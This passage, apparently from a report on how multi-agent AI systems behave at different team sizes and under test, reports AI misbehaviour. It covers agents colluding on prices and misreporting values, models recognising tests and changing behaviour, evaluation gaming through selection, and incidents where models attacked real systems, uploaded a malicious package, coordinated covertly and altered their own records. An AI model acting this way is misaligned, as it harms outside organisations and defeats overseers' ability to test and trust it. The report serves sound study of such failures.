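The prompt tells agents to maximize their own points and doesn't mention a wider population. Even so, nearly all populations end up agreeing on one word.

Running a million copies of a language model would be far too expensive, so the researchers simulated populations using a table of each model's word choices. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states, and the table recorded each model's probability of choosing each word in every state. The simulations closely matched smaller experiments that used the models directly. Population sizes ranged from two to a million, according to Quadir's account for City St George's, University of London.

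Flint and colleagues tested four models (Phi-4, GPT-4o, Qwen QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B) on eleven pairs of words. They compared the word that a single agent prefers before it has interacted with anyone with the word that populations settle on. In 1,000 runs with 24 agents, populations of Llama and of GPT-4o departed from the individual preference in three ways:

- Amplified: agents slightly preferred "Mexican" to "American", and populations settled on "Mexican" more often than that preference would suggest.
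- Induced: agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but populations favored "African".
- Reversed: agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations favored "gay".

The word a population converged on also depended on the model. Individual agents had nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his" in all four models, but populations of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his".

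Larger populations were more predictable for every model and word pair. Across GPT-4o populations of four increasing sizes, the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63 percent to 72, 98 and 100 percent. Above some threshold size, every population that reaches agreement chooses the same word. The threshold is two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", while for Qwen with "Black" and "White", chance still affects the outcome in populations of up to about 10,000.

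The reversal from "straight" to "gay" in Llama populations appeared only with six or more agents. A tester who tried only one, two and five agents would have seen no sign of it.

### Why large populations become predictable

To explain this, Flint and colleagues worked out what happens in an infinitely large population. Let x_k be the fraction of agents in memory state k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. Then

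dx_k/dt = −x_k + the sum over all i and j of x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term counts agents leaving state k and the second counts agents arriving. Chance averages out in an infinite population, so the equation gives a single path from any starting point. That path usually ends with every agent remembering only one word. For some word pairs, only one of the two possible agreements is stable. For others, both are stable, and the starting point determines which one the population reaches. Since all agents start with empty memories, an infinite population always reaches the same agreement. In a small population, a few early chance matches can lead the group to the other.

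The theory also accounts for the main exceptions. Large Llama populations often fail to agree on one word from the pairs "old"/"young" and "less"/"more", and the equation predicts a lasting mixture for both pairs.

For this game, a developer can use one model's table of probabilities to calculate how a very large population will behave. Above the threshold, adding more agents does not change the result. But the threshold varies by a factor of thousands between word pairs, and finding it requires simulating populations of many sizes.

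The study was limited to populations of copies of one model, in which any agent could meet any other and the words had no real-world context. Quadir reports that the researchers define bias as a mismatch between individual and group preferences, which differs from a departure from human values. They suggest testing mixed populations and realistic networks next. Flint and colleagues expect similar size effects in collusion and deception but did not test for them. Their results show that a group's behavior can change direction with its size, but not how often this happens in practice.

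### Coding, queueing and pricing

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes more practical tasks. In one, teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. The agents shared a forum and a code repository, and proposed changes to the game as pull requests, which take effect only when someone merges them. With two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, larger teams merged a much smaller share of their requests. The 80-agent teams opened 876 and 980 requests but closed few of them. Many of the changes conflicted, and the agents abandoned them.

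Newer models merged most of their requests even with 80 agents. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview managed this by hardly working together, with each agent keeping mostly to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a lot of shared work. A tester who looked only at the merge rate would have seen little effect of team size in all three models, and would have missed that two of them had avoided the problem by dividing up the files. (The games were poor whatever the team's size. Eighty agents is also far fewer than the 1,200 in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident.)

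Anthropic's job-queue experiment illustrates how adding agents can cause harm even when no agent changes its behavior. The agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that asked for a place 30 times per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. Suppose such a system can handle 100 requests per second. Three agents would send 90, but a fourth would bring the total to 120. Tests with up to three agents would find nothing wrong, although each agent already behaves in the way that causes the overload.

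This is more likely when the agents are copies of one model, because copies tend to make the same choices at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their code branches.

Even small groups of agents colluded on prices. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods with the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic doesn't give separate rates for each number of sellers, so it's unclear whether eight collude less readily than three.

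### How often group effects recur

A comparison between team sizes needs enough repetitions to separate the effect of size from chance. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often small groups of language models cause problems without being instructed to.

In their pricing game, three sellers with a unit cost of 10 set prices for ten rounds and could send each other messages. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose steadily or stayed high. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none of five when the prompt also recommended valuing long-term returns, and in three of five when it added a patient, reward-seeking personality.

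Other problems were more consistent. In a simulated exploration task, only one drone could see the map, and it relayed the value of each location to its teammate. It gave false values in all eight runs, and 72 of its 128 reports were wrong. In another task, three agents had to claim every step of a project. When two of the three steps offered low rewards, they left the project incomplete in all three runs. In a third task, agents competed for time on a processor, and the first to finish a job could move a competitor to the front of the queue. The first finisher did this in four of six runs, sometimes explaining that it wanted an ally.

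The conference version, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, concludes that such effects arise "with non-trivial frequency". The misreporting result supports this well, since misreporting occurred in all eight runs, which implies a rate of at least 69 percent with 95 percent confidence. The pricing results are much less certain. Finding no collusion in five runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 45 percent, and distinguishing a rate of 20 percent from one of 60 percent takes about 20 runs of each kind. Each task also used a fixed number of agents, so the rates don't indicate what would happen with more agents.

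### Trained controllers at new sizes

The clearest measurements for small trained controllers come from simulated drones. Batra, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained a policy with eight drones that fly in formation, then ran it with up to 128 (*Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Each drone observes only six neighbors, so the network can run with any number of drones.

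| Drones | Collisions per drone per minute, original policy | After extra training at the new size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 5.36 | 0.29 |
| 128 | 8.63 | 1.37 |

With the original policy, a drone in the largest swarm collided over 400 times as often as one in the swarm of eight. Doubling the swarm from 16 to 32 multiplied the collision rate by ten, but doubling it from 64 to 128 multiplied it by only 1.6, so testers could not have extrapolated a simple trend from the smaller swarms. Batra and colleagues explain that larger swarms put the drones in situations unlike those in training. They attribute much of the remaining collision rate at 128 drones to cascades, in which one collision affects several drones.

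Extra training at each new team size removed most of the collisions and took a fifth as long as the original training, but it also changed the policy. If the operators retrained the search drones for a team of 40, their tests of the old policy would no longer apply to the drones they were about to fly.

Adding agents can also improve or worsen a team's performance, depending on the task. In *s3* ("simple scaling of swarms"), Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four small language models that decided when to work alone and when to exchange messages, then tested teams of one to 16 without retraining.

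In one task, each agent received a private number, and the team had to submit a sorted list of all of them. Teams of four succeeded 93 percent of the time. The trained teams continued to outperform teams trained with two other methods at sizes up to 12 agents, but all of them did poorly at 16. Part of the reason is that each agent in a larger team needs to receive more numbers to complete the list. If each number reaches a given agent with independent probability q, that agent receives all the others with probability q^(N − 1) in a team of N. With q = 0.8, this is 51 percent for four agents and 3.5 percent for 16. Even if any of the 16 agents could submit the list, the team would succeed at most 16 × 3.5 = 56 percent of the time.

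In the other task, the agents searched a branching set of rooms for an exit, and the team succeeded if any agent found it. Adding agents helped. If each agent searches independently and finds the exit 30 percent of the time, a team of four succeeds 76 percent of the time and a team of eight succeeds 94 percent of the time. The trained teams did better than independent searchers, by about seven percentage points with six agents, because they divided up the rooms. Jha and colleagues note that they used only two tasks, small models and one training run per condition.

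Small changes in team size may matter little. In *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026), a policy trained in a team of four performed nearly as well in teams of three to five as policies trained at those sizes. Experience in a group also seems to help. *How swarm size during evolution impacts the behavior, generalizability, and brain complexity* (2018) reports that simulated creatures evolved alone did badly in a swarm, while those evolved in swarms did fairly well in swarms of other sizes, up to 72.

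Adding agents to a fixed space also makes it more crowded. Kaiser and Hamann (2024), in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, varied the crowding separately by keeping the number of simulated robots at 100 and changing the size of their grid. They tested 50 controllers that had evolved on a grid 16 cells wide and made the robots form patterns such as lines and clusters. The overall mix of patterns did not change significantly on grids from 13 to 24 cells wide, but it did on smaller and larger ones. Half of the controllers produced the same or a similar pattern on all grids from 13 to 30 cells wide, while the rest did so only on some of them. A stable overall mix therefore does not guarantee that a particular controller will keep its behavior.

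Kaiser and Hamann classified what the robots did, whereas most of the other studies measured rewards, collisions or success. Those measurements provide evidence about whether performance transfers to a new team size, but much less about whether strategies do. A team of 40 search drones that started using bait might even score better than the team of twelve.

### Proving a property for every team size

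The main reply to these experiments is that testing every team size may be unnecessary if someone can prove a property for all sizes at once. Such a proof is called parameterized verification, where the parameter is the number of agents. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the example of proving that two agents will never be in a restricted area together, however many agents there are.

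Some of these proofs rely on a cutoff, a team size chosen so that any property proved for teams up to that size also holds for all larger teams. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) illustrates this with robots that each move along their own track from position 0. Every robot should stop at position 2, 3 or 4. Its sensor can be wrong by one position, and it halts when the sensor reads 3 or more.

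At positions 0 and 1, the sensor cannot read more than 2, so the robot never stops too early. At position 4, the sensor reads at least 3, so the robot stops there if it hasn't already. The cutoff is 1, meaning that checking one robot is enough for any number of robots, because this property concerns one robot at a time and the robots do not interfere with each other.

Another property is that when one robot in a pair halts, it can be certain that the other is also in the target zone. The cutoff for this property is 2, so Kouvaros and Lomuscio's program proved it for any number of robots by checking a system of two, which took under 0.1 seconds. An ordinary check of 90 robots had not finished building its model after an hour.

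The proof has two steps. First, ignoring all but two robots in any run with n robots leaves a possible run for two, so the extra robots have not made anything new possible for the pair. Second, any run with two robots becomes a possible run for n when we add robots that copy one of the two, so a fault that can occur with two can also occur with n.

### Where the proof stops applying

This argument depends on strong assumptions. The agents must be identical and have a finite number of states, and an agent's action must not affect another agent's state unless all the agents take it together. The property must be written in a restricted logic that excludes statements about the next step, because such statements could be used to count the agents. Kouvaros and Lomuscio point out that without such restrictions the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

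Many teams run copies of one network, so their agents are identical, but the assumption about interaction is much harder to satisfy. When one search drone draws off the interceptors, it changes what its teammates observe and what they can safely do. If an analyst ignores that drone, the remaining tracks may no longer be a possible run for a smaller team, because nothing in them would have made the interceptors turn away. The first step of the proof then fails. Other proofs allow more interaction, but someone would have to establish a cutoff for the kind of interaction these drones have.

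*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) treats direct verification of neural policies as intractable and instead checks decision trees trained to imitate the networks. Trees that used the agents' raw observations reached only 78.2 percent accuracy, so the researchers designed 50 candidate features to improve the match. A proof about a tree does not cover situations where the network acts differently, and a rare strategy could easily appear in those situations.

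Methods that check the networks themselves usually work for a fixed team size. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) handles networks with memory, but for a set number of agents. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (2024) checks agents in pairs and demonstrates the method with up to ten. Checking pairs makes sense for collisions, which involve two agents. Bait involves the whole team and the interceptors, so an analyst who checked each pair separately could miss it.

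*Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) argues that most proofs about swarms leave out continuous quantities such as position and speed, although these may determine which group behaviors emerge. Its models include them by combining a controller's separate modes with equations for continuous change. But whether such a system can reach a forbidden state is undecidable in general, and the size of the combined model grows exponentially with the number of robots.

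Real hardware can also violate a proof's assumptions. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, surveyed 330 papers on swarms and found that only 1 percent included outdoor experiments with more than three drones. They instead check for collisions during flight. Each drone calculates every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcasts the result, and the others check for overlap with their own. This worked with eight drones outdoors. However, each check took about half a second, mostly because the drones broadcast over a shared radio network, so a much larger swarm might not finish its checks fast enough. The method also covers only collisions, and bait can work without one.

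### When a test at one size supports a claim about another

A cutoff proof justifies the broadest claim, covering every larger team, but only for the property proved and for agents that match the proof's assumptions. Without such a proof, the tester needs some other reason to think the change in team size won't matter.

One possible reason is that the agents will receive the same kinds of observation as before. If each search drone observes only its six nearest teammates, and 40 drones keep the same spacing as 12, their networks may receive familiar inputs. Testers can check this without knowing what strategy to look for, by simulating 40 drones and measuring how many observations fall outside the range recorded with 12. They also need to check whatever the drones share, such as airspace, radio capacity and the interceptors' attention, since the agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue did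 not need unfamiliar observations to overload it.

Results from sizes both below and above the planned one also give some evidence of how the team will behave at the planned size, especially if behavior stays the same across the range. Andrea Baronchelli, the senior researcher on the naming-game study, told Quadir that testers have to "sweep the range" of sizes. Behavior could still differ at an untested size within that range, since Llama's reversal appeared between five agents and six.

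Each team size also needs its own runs. The 3,000 clean runs with twelve drones put no upper limit on how often a team of 40 uses an unwanted strategy. If the testers instead divide 3,000 runs equally among teams of 6, 12, 20, 40 and 60, and all the runs are clean, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 200 for each size.

Testing small teams can be useful even if nobody plans to fly them. Twelve drones never use bait against eight interceptors, but six drones facing the same eight are outnumbered. If the networks respond to being outnumbered rather than to a fixed number of interceptors, a few runs with the smaller team could reveal the strategy.

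## Systems that behave differently under test

Even a test with the right number of agents in the right situations is informative only if the team would behave the same way in real use. Evaluation gaming breaks that link, and it can come about in three ways:

- Recognition: the system detects that it is in a test and changes its behavior as a result.
- Simulator differences: a policy responds to some feature that happens to differ between the simulator and the field.
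- Selection: developers test many versions of a team and keep those that pass, including any whose unwanted strategy the test doesn't bring out.

To recognize a test, a system must be able to tell it from real use. Selection and differences between the simulator and real use can change behavior without that ability or any intent, so they can affect even the small networks that fly drones.

### Drones that pass by accident

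The search drones' networks do not represent whether they are being tested, but the drones may still behave differently in a test because simulated radar may be cleaner than real radar. For example, a simulator might show each interceptor as exactly one radar contact, while real radar adds false contacts that make eight interceptors look like thirteen. The twelve drones would then search as usual against eight interceptors in the simulator, but in the field they would react to the same eight as if they were outnumbered, and one drone would fly into the defenses.

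Developers can test many candidate teams and discard those that fail. Suppose they train 1,000 versions of the drone team. Of these, 100 use bait in the tested situations, 50 use it only in situations the test doesn't include, and 850 never use it. Discarding the 100 that fail lowers the share of versions with the strategy from 15 percent to 5.6 percent (50 of 900).

Suppose the developers retrain the 100 failures until they pass, and this removes bait from 60 but only suppresses it in the tested situations in the other 40. All 1,000 versions now pass, but 90 of them use bait where the test can't reveal it, up from 50. Because the test can't detect bait in those 90, passing it again is no further evidence that a version doesn't use bait.

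Repeating a test until it comes out clean has a similar effect. A version that baits in one run out of 1,000 has a 61 percent chance of passing a 500-run test. If the developers allow three attempts and accept the first clean one, the chance rises to 94 percent.

Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests out of both training and selection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its language models, describes some tests of resistance to misuse in which half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training, and added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

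### Organisms that stopped replicating

Selection can produce behavior that looks like deliberate hiding. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Charles Ofria with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing time. Ofria wanted to know how they evolve to withstand frequent mutations. Organisms that performed certain tasks gained extra computing time and so replicated faster, and he needed to keep that advantage from obscuring the result.

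He therefore tried to block every mutation that sped up replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates in the main population stayed level for a while, then started to rise.

Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population.

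He changed the test to draw its inputs from the same random distribution as the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. Testing each mutant ten times would cut that chance to about 1 in 1,000, but an organism that performed the tasks only 7 percent of the time would still pass all ten tests almost half the time.

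This is a single anecdote, and the organisms faced the test at every mutation, so they underwent far more selection than a few hundred versions of a drone team would. It does show that a system with no capacity for intent can evolve to treat test inputs differently. The random behavior that followed also shows why realistic inputs are not enough if the tester runs each test only once.

### How often language models recognize tests

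Recognition in the fuller sense is mainly a concern with language models. Researchers usually measure it by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts and counting the runs in which it mentions that it may be in a test. OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of such recognition than GPT-6 Astra, according to highlights of its November 2026 system card discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The system card for GPT-6 Astra gives rates from tests by OpenAI and by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator.

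The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also tests models before their release. It published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reported the rate AISI found for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控*. Anthropic measured the same model differently, as cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools that read the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript of an automated audit. A judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that recognition of the test appeared to shape a specific choice.

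| Tests | What counted as recognition | Earlier models | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's replayed coding tasks | A mention in written reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 9.6% |
| Apollo's deception and sabotage tests | A mention in written reasoning | GPT-5.5: 27.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 41.1% at the same reasoning effort, 50.6% at the maximum |
| Anthropic's audit | Internal activity linked to a choice | Opus 5: 32%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5.5: 36% | Mythos 5.2: 43% |
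| One AISI test | Considering whether it was under evaluation | Not reported | Mythos 5.2: 96% |

The tests and measures differ too much to compare one row with another, but within each comparison the later model has the higher rate. Artificial-looking tests probably account for some of the very high rates.

Models also sometimes recognize a test without mentioning it in writing. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models directly whether a transcript comes from a test, treats written mentions as a lower bound on recognition. It notes that models without written reasoning mention tests less than 1 percent of the time, though they don't obviously behave as if unaware. It also describes an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, which scored how well tests could be told from real use on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for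 agent transcripts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that separated test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied, with scores above 0.7.

The lower bound may become less informative as models improve. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for the best earlier model. OpenAI warns that reasoning about tests and oversight may stop appearing in readable form.

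### How much recognition changes behavior

A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. To find out whether recognizing a test changes what a model does, researchers can vary what it has reason to believe about its situation and compare the results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment of this kind with two Anthropic models and a task that offered a tempting shortcut. When told in the prompt that the task was part of a test of behavior, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7 percent of runs, compared with 34 percent when not told. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

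The experiment used one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But a difference as large as Fable 5.2's would make a null result very misleading. With a true rate of 34 percent, 20 clean runs in a row would happen about once in 4,000 attempts, but with a rate of 7 percent they would happen almost a quarter of the time.

Other researchers have found much weaker effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behavior was little affected by their saying they were in a test. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognizing a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently. The contrast between the two Fable models fits this finding, so a tester can't use the rate at which a model recognizes tests to correct the test result.

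On replayed coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 53 percent fewer serious misbehaviors by GPT-6 Astra than by GPT-5.6 Sol. To check whether Astra seemed better only because it recognized the test, OpenAI also compared the models on just the tasks in which neither mentioned a test. The reduction there was about 57 percent. Tasks in which a model mentioned a test therefore do not explain the apparent improvement, but Astra may still have behaved better because it recognized tests without saying so.

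Apollo was more cautious about its own tests. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because rates of test recognition were high and testing lasted only three days, Apollo judged that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. A year earlier, it had also been unable to rule out that recognition partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*).

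Anthropic's 43 percent figure has a similar gap. As cheema points out, the company reports how often recognition seemed to shape a choice, but says little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

### Treating the real world as a test

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real organizations' systems. Each model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. An outside partner had built the tests. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error left the tests connected.

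In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was real.

The other cases differed in how the models interpreted that evidence. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could access was real and concluded that this internet was a complete replica. The model later realized its mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the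 fictional target. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, in July 2026, before it had found the Opus 4.6 case. The company then regarded the incidents mainly as operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they mistook them for simulated ones. Anthropic withdrew that explanation after varying the evidence in the Mythos 5 transcript that the environment was real. Stronger evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever let it continue, and that the model was reckless in pursuing its task.

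An evaluator who dismisses misbehavior because the model wrote that nothing was real could therefore miss a problem. A monitoring program that Anthropic tried on the transcripts would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claim that the environment was simulated as true.

In a separate AISI incident, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of its test that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They found that the model often attacked even where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

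The size of the problem in newer models is harder to establish. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time. The newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30 percent of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might act harmfully less often on real systems, but the original incidents are a reason not to count on it.

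Even rare mistakes of this kind could matter when models are used heavily. In 0.76 percent of the real coding sessions behind OpenAI's replayed tasks, the model's reasoning raised the possibility that it was in a test. At that rate, this would happen in 7,600 of every million real tasks. Most of those would be harmless, but a model that is less careful in tests would also be less careful in some of them.

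### Recognition in a team

All these measurements concern one model at a time, and each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved a single instance working alone, so the measurements can't be converted directly into a rate for a team. If each of twelve language-model agents had an independent 9.6 percent chance of recognizing a test, at least one would do so in 70 percent of runs, and it could tell its teammates. If the agents were copies that always reacted alike, the chance that any of them recognized the test would stay at 9.6 percent.

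A team-level measurement would have to cover how often any agent recognizes the test, whether that information spreads, and whether the joint behavior changes. Twelve drones with small networks produce no written reasoning that testers could search for signs of recognition, so the testers can only compare the drones' behavior under different conditions.

### More realistic tests, replays and field comparisons

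Making a test more realistic reduces the differences between the test and real use that a system could respond to. This helps whether the system recognizes that it is being tested or only responds to an accidental difference. For the search drones, the testers could add false radar contacts at the rate that real equipment produces them. However, they still have to know which differences matter, and a system that perfectly imitated a harmless one during tests would pass them all. A theorem makes this second limit precise.

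Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. After some agents used that access against real systems, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened internet controls and added live monitoring.

Testers can replay field data instead of inventing realistic situations. OpenAI did this with coding tasks, much as Williams and colleagues did with conversations. It had GPT-6 Astra redo the last turn of 54,218 tasks from its own staff's past use, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A judge comparing a replay with the original picked the replay as the real one 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34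 of the replays, but it flagged none as part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the rate of flags for a broader plan is at most about 1 in 18,000 tasks of this kind.

That limit applies to behavior in the replays, where GPT-6 Astra mentioned tests more often than models had in the original sessions (9.6 percent against 0.76 percent). OpenAI cautions that several models produced the original sessions, so the replay may not account for the whole gap. Replaying only the last turn would also miss a plan that takes many turns to develop.

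Testing drones against a recording has a more basic flaw, because the recorded interceptors follow their old tracks whatever the drones do. A drone could fly into the defenses without drawing any interceptors away, and the analyst would see an ordinary loss. Starting a simulation from a recorded situation avoids this if the simulated interceptors react to the drones.

Comparing test behavior with field behavior can reveal a difference, whatever its cause. Suppose bait never appears in 3,000 simulated runs but appears in five of the first 500 missions. If the true rates were equal, the chance that all five cases fell among the missions would be (500/3,500)⁵, or about 1 in 17,000. The analyst should match the situations before comparing the rates, since the missions may have included more interceptors.

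Ofria solved his problem in much the same way. He stopped relying on the isolated test, tracked replication rates along each organism's line of descent in the main environment, and removed any organism that was about to replicate faster than its ancestors had. A digital organism is easy to delete in time, but drone operators might learn about bait only after it had caused harm. A field comparison also requires trustworthy records, and language-model agents at OpenAI have tried to alter their own records.

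## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as examined afterwards

Those agents were taking a security test that OpenAI ran in July 2026. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them began working together, and about 700 attacked another company. Outside researchers later studied the records for six days. Their investigation was a very large behavioral characterization, and they already knew that something had gone wrong when they began it.

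### A test of single agents that produced a team

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate environments, and some ran for days.

Within a day, agents had begun to communicate through an internal software service they all used. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the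 agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours the agents had worked out the correct flag for any task, so they had little need to attack anyone. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would check their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI had set up no such check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool this imagined grader. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. The first explanation fits the evidence better, since the agents already had the flags and discussed the grader at length.

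Some agents also risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. Someone reading a single transcript could easily mistake such a run for an ordinary crash, much as the bait drone's track looks like a navigation fault. The drones' shared reward favors sacrifice, but these agents had separate tasks and gained nothing themselves.

### What brought the strategy out

Impossible tasks were a major cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join. Axios's *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* quotes one agent's reasoning, which combines two of the causes: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should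 continue."

The shared service put stuck agents in contact, and so many agents were running at once that many were stuck at the same time. The agent that founded the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then organized hundreds of others, so the project outlasted the agent that started it. Controlled studies of group size change one condition at a time, but here all the conditions were present together, so we can't tell from the incident alone how much each one contributed.

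OpenAI had seen signs of the strategy earlier. In May, an internal team noticed agents in training leaving notes for each other, as well as some forbidden internet access. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the shared service. It replaced the service, which erased the board, and resumed testing on July 7. About 20 hours after the new runs began, agents were messaging each other again. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the board's significance.

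Nobody found the attack by routinely studying the agents' behavior. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, and after a security alert on July 19, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on July 20. The strategy was not especially rare. If OpenAI launched 40,000 agents, then 3 percent of them used the board, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those agents. A reader would still have had to notice the messages in a very long transcript.

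OpenAI later searched the records of millions of training and test runs. In one training run for the research model, unauthorized communication stayed about as common throughout, but its more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight made such behavior easier to find. The evidence was in the training records before the attack, but nobody was searching for it in this way.

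### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They made three two-day visits to OpenAI's offices. At first they had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of intrusion, so they were useful for studying the intrusion but not representative of what else the agents did.

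The investigators also had a copy of the message board, which they used to check how much was missing from the transcripts. They took a random sample of 100 messages, 15 of which concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found the author in only three cases. OpenAI searched again and found six, so the first search had missed half of them. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 attack messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

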